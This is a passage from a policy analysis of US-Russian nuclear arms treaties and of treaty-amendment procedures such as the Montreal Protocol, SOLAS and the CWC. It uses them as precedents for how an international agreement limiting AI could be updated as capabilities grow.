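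The two sides also revised the limits slowly compared with how fast they added weapons. Between the end of 1972, just after the SALT II talks began, and the end of 1979, they added nearly 7,000 warheads. The quickest of the main agreements, reached at Vladivostok, took two years and was not a treaty. That was longer than the about eighteen months that separated a dangerous rise from a slower one in the earlier example. START I took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. By then, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join the treaty because they had Soviet weapons on their territory.

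## From START II to the expiry of New START

President Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II in January 1993, almost two years before START I, the treaty it was meant to follow, entered into force in December 1994. Bush had proposed START II's main idea less than a year before the signing. Later negotiators were about as quick, so revising an arms treaty doesn't have to take the nine years that START I took.

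| Agreement | Time in negotiation | From signature to entry into force | Limit on each side's long-range warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II (1993) | About 1 year | Never entered into force | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | About 6 months | 1 year | 1,700 to 2,200 |
| New START (2010) | About 1 year | 10 months | 1,550 |

The negotiators of START II and New START saved time by reusing START I's definitions and inspection methods, while the Moscow Treaty's negotiators did so by leaving out most of the details.

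### START II and the two parliaments

START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that create the strongest incentive to strike first. The ban would have been much harder on Russia than on the United States. In 1990 the Soviet Union had more than half of its long-range warheads on such missiles, while the United States had most of its warheads on submarines and bombers. Russia would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles just to reach its permitted total, and it couldn't afford them.

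The terms reflected a shift in power. The Soviet Union had dissolved, the Russian economy was shrinking and Yeltsin wanted Western help, so he was willing to accept worse terms. But he needed the consent of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, where Communists and nationalists were strong. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Duma put off its vote in December 1998, after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and again the next spring, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

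In 1997 the two governments tried to rescue START II by revising it. They moved the deadline for the cuts from January 2003 to the end of 2007, which gave Russia more time to replace its missiles. They also agreed on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed. These changes needed ratification too. The Duma approved START II in April 2000 on condition that the US Senate accepted the 1997 agreements, but President Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, whose Republican majority opposed new limits on missile defence.

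START II therefore failed mainly because of domestic ratification, though the power shift contributed by producing terms that many Russian legislators thought unfair. Of the three treaties, START II followed the change in the balance of power most closely, and it was the only one that never took effect. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a government may be unable to win approval at home even for a concession that is in its interest.

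### Why the United States left the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

Bush wanted to defend American territory against a small number of missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. The interceptors were new, but the treaty's broad definition of missile defence covered them. That definition had kept the treaty from becoming technically obsolete, but it also meant that the United States had to change the treaty or leave once it wanted a nationwide defence.

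In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology was ready, an early warning that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration tried to change the treaty first. In 2000 it proposed an amendment to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska, and Russia refused. Russia had the kind of veto that Fearon thought would make a division last, but the United States could still leave with six months' notice, and it did so in 2002.

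The withdrawal seemed to do little harm at first. President Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. At the end of 2017, the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. Russian officials worried more about what the United States might build later without a limit. In March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. These weapons later gave American politicians a reason to reject the old limits on Russia's arsenal as outdated.

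### From the Moscow Treaty to New START

The Moscow Treaty was about 500 words long. Its limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was to expire. It had no rules for counting warheads and no inspections of its own, and each side could store the warheads it removed. Bush had planned to make the cuts without a treaty, and signed one mainly because Russia wanted a legal commitment.

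The two sides relied on START I for inspections. It expired in December 2009, before its replacement was ready, so they had no inspections for fourteen months.

President Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile instead of assuming a fixed number for each type. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, when the United States declared 1,350 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,444.

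The two governments never agreed on another reduction after 2010, so New START's ceilings stayed the same until the treaty expired. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed warheads by up to a third, but Russia declined, citing American missile defences among other reasons.

New START nearly lapsed in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted China to join, then offered Russia a one-year extension combined with a freeze on all warheads, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze. President Biden dropped these conditions and extended the treaty for five years, two days before it was due to end. He could do this quickly because the treaty already provided for an extension without a Senate vote, but it allowed only one.

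### How New START broke down

The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission.

Russia formally suspended New START in February 2023. CFR's *U.S.-Russia Arms Control Treaty Set to Expire* attributes the halt in inspections to American military support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep respecting the numerical limits, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The United States could no longer check this properly, and it stopped sharing its own data in response to the suspension. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2024.

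Thomas Wright, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the treaty had become a "zombie extension". He thought the United States should not have kept observing the limits unconditionally. But without the limits, either side could have added warheads to its existing missiles, and the other could not have used inspections to count them.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the offer was meant to allow time to negotiate a new framework. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). That day, Trump posted that nuclear experts should instead work on a "new, improved,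 and modernized Treaty".

Each government blames the other. Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and accused Russia of grossly violating it. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told the state-owned outlet Sputnik that Washington wanted to be free to expand its arsenal (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). American politicians gave another reason before the treaty expired. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) describes a growing consensus in Congress and the administration that any new agreement had to cover Russia's new types of weapons and China's growing arsenal. The Russian and American explanations are compatible, since the United States might want more warheads in response to China's buildup.

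### Why a third state makes equal limits harder

China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700, including warheads in storage.

Equal ceilings were a simple solution for two states, but they may not satisfy three. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. Each country's total would then have to be larger than the other's, which is impossible.

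Russia has already hinted at such demands. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in October 2026 that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has stopped publishing how large it is.

The problem would be easier if each state only wanted to be sure it could retaliate after an attack. It could then accept fewer warheads than its rivals, as China did for decades. If states insist on equality, the third state's growth is a problem even when it threatens nobody's ability to retaliate.

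China also has reason to wait, as rising states usually do, because a freeze today would preserve its inferiority, much as the American proposal of 1973 would have preserved the Soviet Union's. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that Beijing has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

### What limits and talks exist now

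As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry declared in February that the parties had no remaining obligations under New START, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2026). A week after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would still keep to the limits as long as the United States did, as CBS News reported in *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. Russia can change this one-sided policy at any time. The German broadcaster DW reported at the time of expiry that the United States had announced no plan to observe the limits. By contrast, both countries had promised to comply with SALT II when they observed it without ratifying it.

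Some older arrangements to reduce the risk of accidental war survive. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, as do China and Russia. The United States and China have no such agreement, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Talks on new limits have not begun. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In September, Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

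On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons and sets no limits or timetable. The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov called the meeting a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three countries had not yet planned separate consultations on nuclear risks, according to Bashinform, a Russian regional news agency.

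The United States and China have shown a few signs of movement. Before the summit, Xi repeated China's call for complete nuclear disarmament but left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the omission may mean little. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 American weapons. If that is accurate, China hasn't given up the demand, although the cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 weapons.

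American officials have also held quiet talks with China about its arsenal and about an alleged nuclear test in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about what they have proposed. CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

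Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar whom ECFR cites, suggests that China could accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as a first step. China would probably stay below that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has, so accepting it would restrain China very little for now. But it would give the three countries a common number to revise later.

### What caused each failure, and what warning came first

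| Breakdown | Main cause | What contributed | Early warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II never enters into force | Domestic ratification | Wars in Iraq and Yugoslavia, and the dispute over missile defence | The Duma postpones its votes in 1998 and 1999 |
| The United States leaves the ABM Treaty (2002) | A new technology that the treaty prohibited | North Korea's missile programme | Congress backs missile defence in 1999, and Russia refuses an amendment in 2000 |
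| Russia suspends New START (2023) | An unrelated conflict, the war in Ukraine | Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic | Russia refuses to readmit inspectors in 2022 |
| New START expires without a successor (2026) | A third state, China | Russia's new weapons and its suspension of the treaty | Russia declines further cuts in 2013, and the United States demands that China join in 2020 |

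The main reason New START expired in 2026 without a successor is debatable. The war in Ukraine had ended the regular talks in which the United States and Russia might have prepared one. But the United States had made China's participation a condition two years before the invasion, and kept asking for it afterwards.

A power shift between the United States and Russia was not the main cause of any of the four failures, and no declining state attacked in any of them. But the bargaining models help explain the expiry of New START in 2026 when applied to the United States and China, because China was growing stronger and a treaty between the United States and Russia could not adjust to that.

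Warning signs appeared years before New START expired. Its parties had already stopped improving the treaty when the last inspection took place, almost six years before expiry, yet both sides kept promising to respect its limits for most of those six years. Someone monitoring an AI agreement should therefore pay more attention to cancelled inspections and rejected amendments than to declarations of compliance. There could be much less time to react under an AI agreement, because satellite images can still show how many missile silos a country has after inspectors leave, but not what a data centre's chips are doing.

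### Whether this is a fair precedent for AI

The record gives some support to step-by-step renegotiation. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) credits the treaties with largely preventing an unrestrained build-up for more than half a century. They survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, a far larger political change than their negotiators had planned for. In *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (2021), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon made the broader case that deterrence was too dangerous by itself and that decades of diplomacy helped make it survivable.

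The strategist Colin Gray argued almost the opposite in *House of Cards* (1992). He thought states can agree on serious arms limits only when their political relations are good enough that the limits matter little, and that they fail to agree when rivalry makes limits most necessary. The deep cuts around the end of the Cold War and the breakdown after the invasion of Ukraine fit his view well. The agreements of the 1970s fit it less well because the two sides were still bitter rivals, though those agreements also restrained them less.

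The Cold War was an easy test of whether rivals can bargain over power if Kissinger was right that the United States could always retaliate. Brendan Green, a political scientist, disputes his view in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), arguing that American leaders saw the nuclear balance as fragile and used arms control partly to steer the competition towards technologies in which they were ahead. If Green is right, the agreements are stronger evidence that states can bargain when power is at stake, but weaker evidence that such bargaining will slow a race.

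Rivals in AI would lack the rough parity that made equal ceilings acceptable in the 1970s. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so an equal ceiling would either require the United States to give up most of its lead or let China's computing power grow several times over before the limit affected it. Coe and Vaynman's work also suggests that these treaties exist partly because missiles are easy to count, so the cases that produced agreements were probably easier than those that didn't.

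Another difficulty is that treaties are slow to take effect. Even the Moscow Treaty took about a year and a half from the first offer to entry into force, and New START took nearly two years. If governments had begun negotiating at the start of the eighteen-month rise in the earlier example, their treaty would have entered into force only around the time the rise ended. The 2021 extension of New START was much faster, but it changed only the end date.

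The nuclear relationship between the United States and China is probably a closer precedent than the one between the United States and Russia. The United States and China lead in AI, their nuclear arsenals are unequal, and China's smaller arsenal is growing quickly. The two countries have never agreed on a limit. They last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to hold another meeting because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan.

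The American–Russian treaties suggest that rivals can agree on limits on large, countable things such as data centres, and revise them every few years, if neither fears that the other is about to disarm it. They give little reason to expect that the United States and China could keep adjusting limits on AI capabilities while one of them was pulling ahead.

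## Writing rules that can be updated quickly

Treaties are slow partly because governments have to approve them at home after the negotiators finish. New START took ten months to enter into force, and START II never did, although both governments wanted it. An amendment usually has to go through the same process. By default, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The rest keep their old obligations, so members of the same treaty can be bound by different rules.

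The delay can be long even when the change is to an organisation's own governing body. In November 1993, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted to enlarge its governing council. Two-thirds of members had to accept the change, which took effect nine years later, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*. Members voted to change the council again in December 2021, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* still listed that change as not in force in mid-2026.

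Some treaties avoid most of this delay through simplified amendment, a procedure for changing part of a treaty without a new round of ratification. Governments approve the procedure when they join, and that approval covers later changes.

### Changing the ozone limits by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can adjust the size and timing of those limits at their regular meetings. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months beforehand. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide.

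An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A country that objects can avoid the adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

Originally, the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest consumers. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among the others. Either group could then block a decision, but no single country could.

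In December 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which had replaced more damaging chemicals. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a percentage in the limit's formula from 3.1 to 2.8. The change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least fourteen months. Earlier adjustments, agreed in London in June 1990, took effect about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

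The parties cannot add a new chemical by adjustment. That takes an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the United Nations, the parties used both procedures at the same meeting in September 1997. The adjustments were due to take effect six months after the official notice, but the amendment did not enter into force until November 1999.

### Treating silence as consent

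Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*, and in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included them all.

The new convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government accepts a change unless it objects in time. i-law's *2003 Amendments to the International Convention* reproduces the rules. Two-thirds of the governments voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can adopt an amendment, as long as at least a third of all members are present. Members then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object or the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise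 it takes effect six months after the objection period ends.

A government that objects to an amendment does not have to follow it, but other governments then need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers, so opting out can be expensive. A government that needs more time can delay applying the amendment by up to a year. Amendments to the convention's main articles and the first chapter of its annex still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the members.

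Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, according to IMO. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members wanted new security rules for ships and ports. They agreed in November 2001 to review the existing rules, adopted new ones in December 2002 and brought them into force on 1 July 2004. The procedure took more than two and a half years, even in a widely shared emergency.

### Adding Novichok to the list of chemical weapons

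The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its annex lists the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Under *Article XV*, any member can propose a change to this list. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, evaluates the proposal within 60 days. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

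If no member objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. If any member objects, the next conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the official notice, and no member can opt out.

Members cannot use this procedure to change the convention's articles or its rules on challenge inspections, which let one member demand access to a suspicious site in another. Those changes require an ordinary amendment, which fails if any member votes against it. If none does, every member that voted for it must then ratify it.

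The list did not change for the convention's first 23 years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how the first change came about. In March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In April, Guatemala suggested updating the list, but the procedure starts only when a member makes a formal proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one on 16 October.

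The Executive Council supported their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia objected on 9 April, shortly before the 90 days ran out. It had made a rival proposal, which the Council rejected largely because the OPCW's staff found that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria. Russia then revised its proposal, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia dropped its opposition after the others accepted its additions.

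The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), though Kelle gives 20 June. Without Russia's objection, they could have taken effect around October 2019. One country without a veto could therefore delay the update by about eight months and use the time to bargain.

The delay did less harm than it might have because the convention already banned Novichoks as weapons before anyone listed them. The list determined only what countries had to declare and what inspectors could check. In August 2020, two months after the update, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was still not on the list. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several listed chemicals. An AI agreement that banned only named training methods would have the same weakness as the list, so it would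 need a broad ban as well.

### Leaving the details to a commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to help carry out SALT I. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the commission could act only when both agreed. It discussed suspected violations in private and worked out procedures the treaties had left open, such as how to dismantle old missile launchers so that the other side could confirm they were gone.

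The commission's procedures for dismantling weapons took effect when the two governments signed them on 3 July 1974. On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement that cut the number of missile defence sites each side was allowed from two to one. That agreement changed a treaty limit, so both countries had to ratify it, and it didn't take effect until May 1976.

New START drew the same distinction explicitly. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the detailed rules on inspections and data without ratification if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change needed the same approval as the original treaty. Neither government could outvote the other, and Russia stopped the commission's work in 2022 by calling off a meeting.

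### Comparing treaty time with AI progress

Two estimates from 2026 suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the figure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic put it at roughly four in *When AI builds itself*. The table shows how many doublings would fit into each case above.

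| Procedure | Case | Time to legal effect | Four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Enlarging IMO's council | 9 years from adoption in 1993 | 27 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Tightening a limit in 1995 | At least 14 months from proposal | At least 3½ |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship and port security | About 31 months from the decision to review the rules in 2001 | About 8 |
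| Technical change under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Adding Novichoks | Nearly 20 months from the proposal in 2018 | About 5 |
| SALT I commission | Procedures for dismantling weapons | About 18 months from the commission's creation in 1972 | About 4½ |

Five doublings mean that AI could complete tasks 32 times as long by the end of the procedure as at the start. This does not by itself show that the treaties are too slow, because a state's chance of winning a war does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks its AI can complete alone.

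Bargaining depends on how far power shifts while governments change the rules. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by 1.5 percentage points a month. It would grow by 21 points during the fourteen-month ozone procedure and by 30 during the twenty-month chemical weapons procedure. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, one round of bargaining can accommodate a shift of at most 25 points, so only the ozone procedure would be fast enough.

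Faster amendment makes the shift in each round smaller, but it does not slow the rise as a whole.

### Why states plan to renegotiate

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studies why states make many agreements short-term and plan in advance to renegotiate them. She models states that expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will be divided only by trying it. A state may refuse to sign a permanent agreement because it could be stuck with a bad share. The state risks much less if the agreement is due for renegotiation after a few years.

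Renegotiation takes time and effort, and it helps only if the states can tell what effect the agreement had. Koremenos uses the word "noise" for everything else that affects their results. When there is a lot of noise, states learn little from experience and have less reason to plan a renegotiation.

Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Countries such as Italy and West Germany, which had nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, didn't know how much the restrictions would hurt them commercially. They compromised on a 25-year term, with reviews every five years and a decision at the end on whether to continue. In 1995, after 25 years of experience with the treaty, the members extended it indefinitely.

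In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. The theory predicted that states would choose a limited duration more often when they faced more uncertainty or disliked risk more, and less often when renegotiation was costly. The data mostly supported these predictions.

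This is good evidence that states design flexible agreements deliberately, but it does not show that renegotiation succeeds when one side is becoming stronger. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were mainly learning how much the treaty would burden them. Koremenos examined changes in bargaining power in a 2002 article on coffee agreements. From 1962 onwards, exporting and importing countries negotiated a series of limited-term agreements that divided up export quotas. The quotas collapsed in 1989 after members failed to agree on how to redivide them. Planned renegotiation had worked for much of that period, but nobody's security was at stake.

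An AI agreement would involve great uncertainty, which favours a short duration, but also a lot of noise, which would make it hard to tell what effect the agreement had. Suppose Chinese models caught up with American ones two years after the countries agreed to limit computing power. The cause could be the limit, smuggled chips or better research. If the governments disagreed about the cause, they would probably also disagree about what to change.

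### How a draft AI agreement handles updates

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with unusually detailed rules for updating it. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would halt dangerous progress rather than manage a gradual rise. It would still need frequent updates, because its main limit is on the computing power used in training, and developers keep learning to do more with less.

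The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add members and would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. The update rules have several levels:

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a computing limit or to the boundaries of banned research | The Director-General | At once, but for only 30 days unless the Council approves it |
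| Other technical definitions and safeguards | The technical body proposes, and either country can veto | The draft sets no fixed delay |
| Amendment of the articles | The Council, by consensus | As soon as the Council agrees |
| General review | A conference of all parties | Three years after entry into force, then every three years |

The Director-General's emergency power works much faster than anything in the earlier treaties. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for the same results by a factor of about 7.2. If researchers made a similar discovery, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day, and the governments would have a month to discuss a permanent change.

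A month is very little time, though, given that the OPCW's Council took 90 days to make a recommendation on Novichoks. If either country refused to approve the new limit, the old one would return. The draft's article on the technical body doesn't say whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again on the thirty-first day. If so, the emergency power could become permanent without either government's consent. If not, a country that wanted the higher limit would only have to wait for it to return.

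The veto also has opposite effects in different parts of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If the Council were deadlocked, the computing limit would stay the same and gradually allow more capable models. But the draft also restricts larger training runs to a list of approved methods. A deadlock would keep new methods off this list, so the rule would remain strict. Negotiators who expect deadlock and want caution to be the default should therefore prefer lists of what is allowed to lists of what is banned.

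### Choosing the review date and the default

Fixed review dates are simple, and neither side can dispute whether one has arrived. But if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold between yearly reviews and about 500-fold between the draft's three-yearly conferences. The draft is meant to stop that growth, so the second figure applies only if it fails. A fixed date can also encourage both sides to race for a stronger position before the talks.

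The parties could agree on a trigger tied to AI progress, for example reopening the limits whenever the best tested model doubled its time horizon. This would require a measure that both sides trust and that still works for the newest models. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results for time horizons above 16 hours, and a government that wanted to avoid talks could keep its best model away from the testers. It would be safer to set a fixed date for talks and let either side call them earlier.

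The agreement also has to specify what happens if the talks fail. Nothing happened when the United States and the Soviet Union missed the five-year deadline set in 1972. An agreement could instead tighten automatically. If the computing limit fell by 24 per cent every three months, it would reach about a third of its original level after a year, just enough to offset the improvement in methods that Scher and colleagues describe.

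Automatic tightening favors the state that loses less from a tighter limit, because that state can refuse every compromise and wait. If the agreement lapses instead, the state that expects to win an unrestricted race has the advantage. Negotiators should therefore look for a default that would hurt both sides about equally.

They also have to keep the default from becoming worse for a state than leaving. Suppose a state gets 50 per cent of the benefits under the present terms and could expect 40 per cent outside the agreement. It would stay if tighter terms reduced its share to 45 per cent, but would have reason to leave if its share fell below 40.

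### Why great powers keep control of important limits

The precedents suggest that great powers let others handle the details but keep control of limits that affect their security. The SALT I commission could decide how to dismantle a launcher, but not how many launchers each side could keep. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update a list of chemicals fairly easily, but it is harder for them to change the rules that let a rival inspect any suspicious site. The Montreal Protocol lets a majority tighten important limits, but those limits apply to chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and industry could develop substitutes.

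Majority voting would also make no difference in an agreement between two states, because neither can outvote the other. An opt-out like the one in SOLAS would not work either. Countries that adopt new ship safety standards can still benefit from them when another country keeps the old ones, but if China or the United States opted out of a tighter AI limit, the other would probably stop observing it too.

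Domestic law is another obstacle. In 2006, a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make American law after the Senate had approved the treaty. The case suggests that Congress and the courts might resist an AI body with broad powers, although it did not concern adjustments, which the protocol itself makes binding.

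Scher and colleagues largely accept the objection by giving each country a veto. But their draft may require more than either country would accept. A state that left would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large AI chip clusters under international supervision. Governments are usually more willing to let others change the rules if they can leave when they dislike the changes. By contrast, the United States could leave the ABM Treaty after six months and keep all its weapons.

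The two governments could reverse the veto, so that an expert body's change stands unless both object. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule for trade disputes, in which a panel's ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. But the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few judges to hear cases. A great power that dislikes a body's decisions can often stop it from working without formally breaking any rule.

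Consent in advance to a limited range of changes looks more realistic. The Senate gave this kind of consent to New START's single extension. An AI treaty could let a technical body set the computing limit anywhere between the agreed maximum and a tenth of it. Legislators would know the worst possible result before they voted, and neither government would have to give an outside body unlimited power.

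If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, such a tenfold range would last about two years. A single discovery as important as the transformer would use up most of it at once. New START took nearly two years from the start of negotiations to entry into force, so governments would have to begin negotiating the next range almost as soon as the first one took effect.

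## Limiting the rate of AI progress

Governments that can't update an agreement as quickly as AI changes could try to slow AI progress. They could agree on a rate cap, a limit on how fast AI capability, or an input such as computing power, may grow. States would then bargain over the power shift itself, whereas Powell and Krainin mostly treat it as something states can only react to.

### When a rising state can bargain over its own growth

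Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would let its growth provoke a war when it could offer to grow less. In his two-round model, the states bargain over territory, as in standard models, and also over resources such as troops and weapons, which bring no benefit in themselves but determine who would win a war.

Suppose the states value both rounds equally, and the rising state's chance of winning a war grows from 30 per cent in the first round to 70 per cent in the second. If the declining state fights at once, it can expect 70 per cent of the territory in both rounds, which is worth 1.4 rounds of the whole territory minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory in the first round. In the second, its rival will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is 30 per cent of the territory minus the cost of war. Waiting is therefore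 worth at most 1.3 minus that cost, so the declining state fights.

Suppose the rising state gives up enough weapons that its chance of winning will grow only to 55 per cent. The declining state can then get up to 1.45 minus the cost of war by waiting, so it can accept a deal. The rising state also does better than it would by fighting. Chadefaux proves that bargaining over resources always prevents war in this basic model, however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been.

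The rising state does not have to promise to be lenient later, because it will lack the means to exploit its rival. But this works only if it can't quickly regain what it gave up. A scrapped battleship takes years to replace, but a state that agrees to leave some AI chips idle could switch them on the next day.

Chadefaux finds several historical cases of states limiting the growth of their own power. In the 18th century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would not attack to stop the French recovery. In 1951, France, West Germany and their partners put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. This let West Germany's economy keep growing but made it hard to turn that growth into weapons without the neighbours noticing. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is more common than it looks, because states often hold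 back without negotiating. That is plausible but hard to test, since a state may also hold back because it lacks money or interest.

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. A state can't hand over knowledge or experience. Chadefaux thinks this seldom matters, because knowledge and experience mostly make material resources more valuable, and a state can give those resources up. AI researchers, for instance, still need chips. Some resources, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, also come in units too large for fine adjustment.

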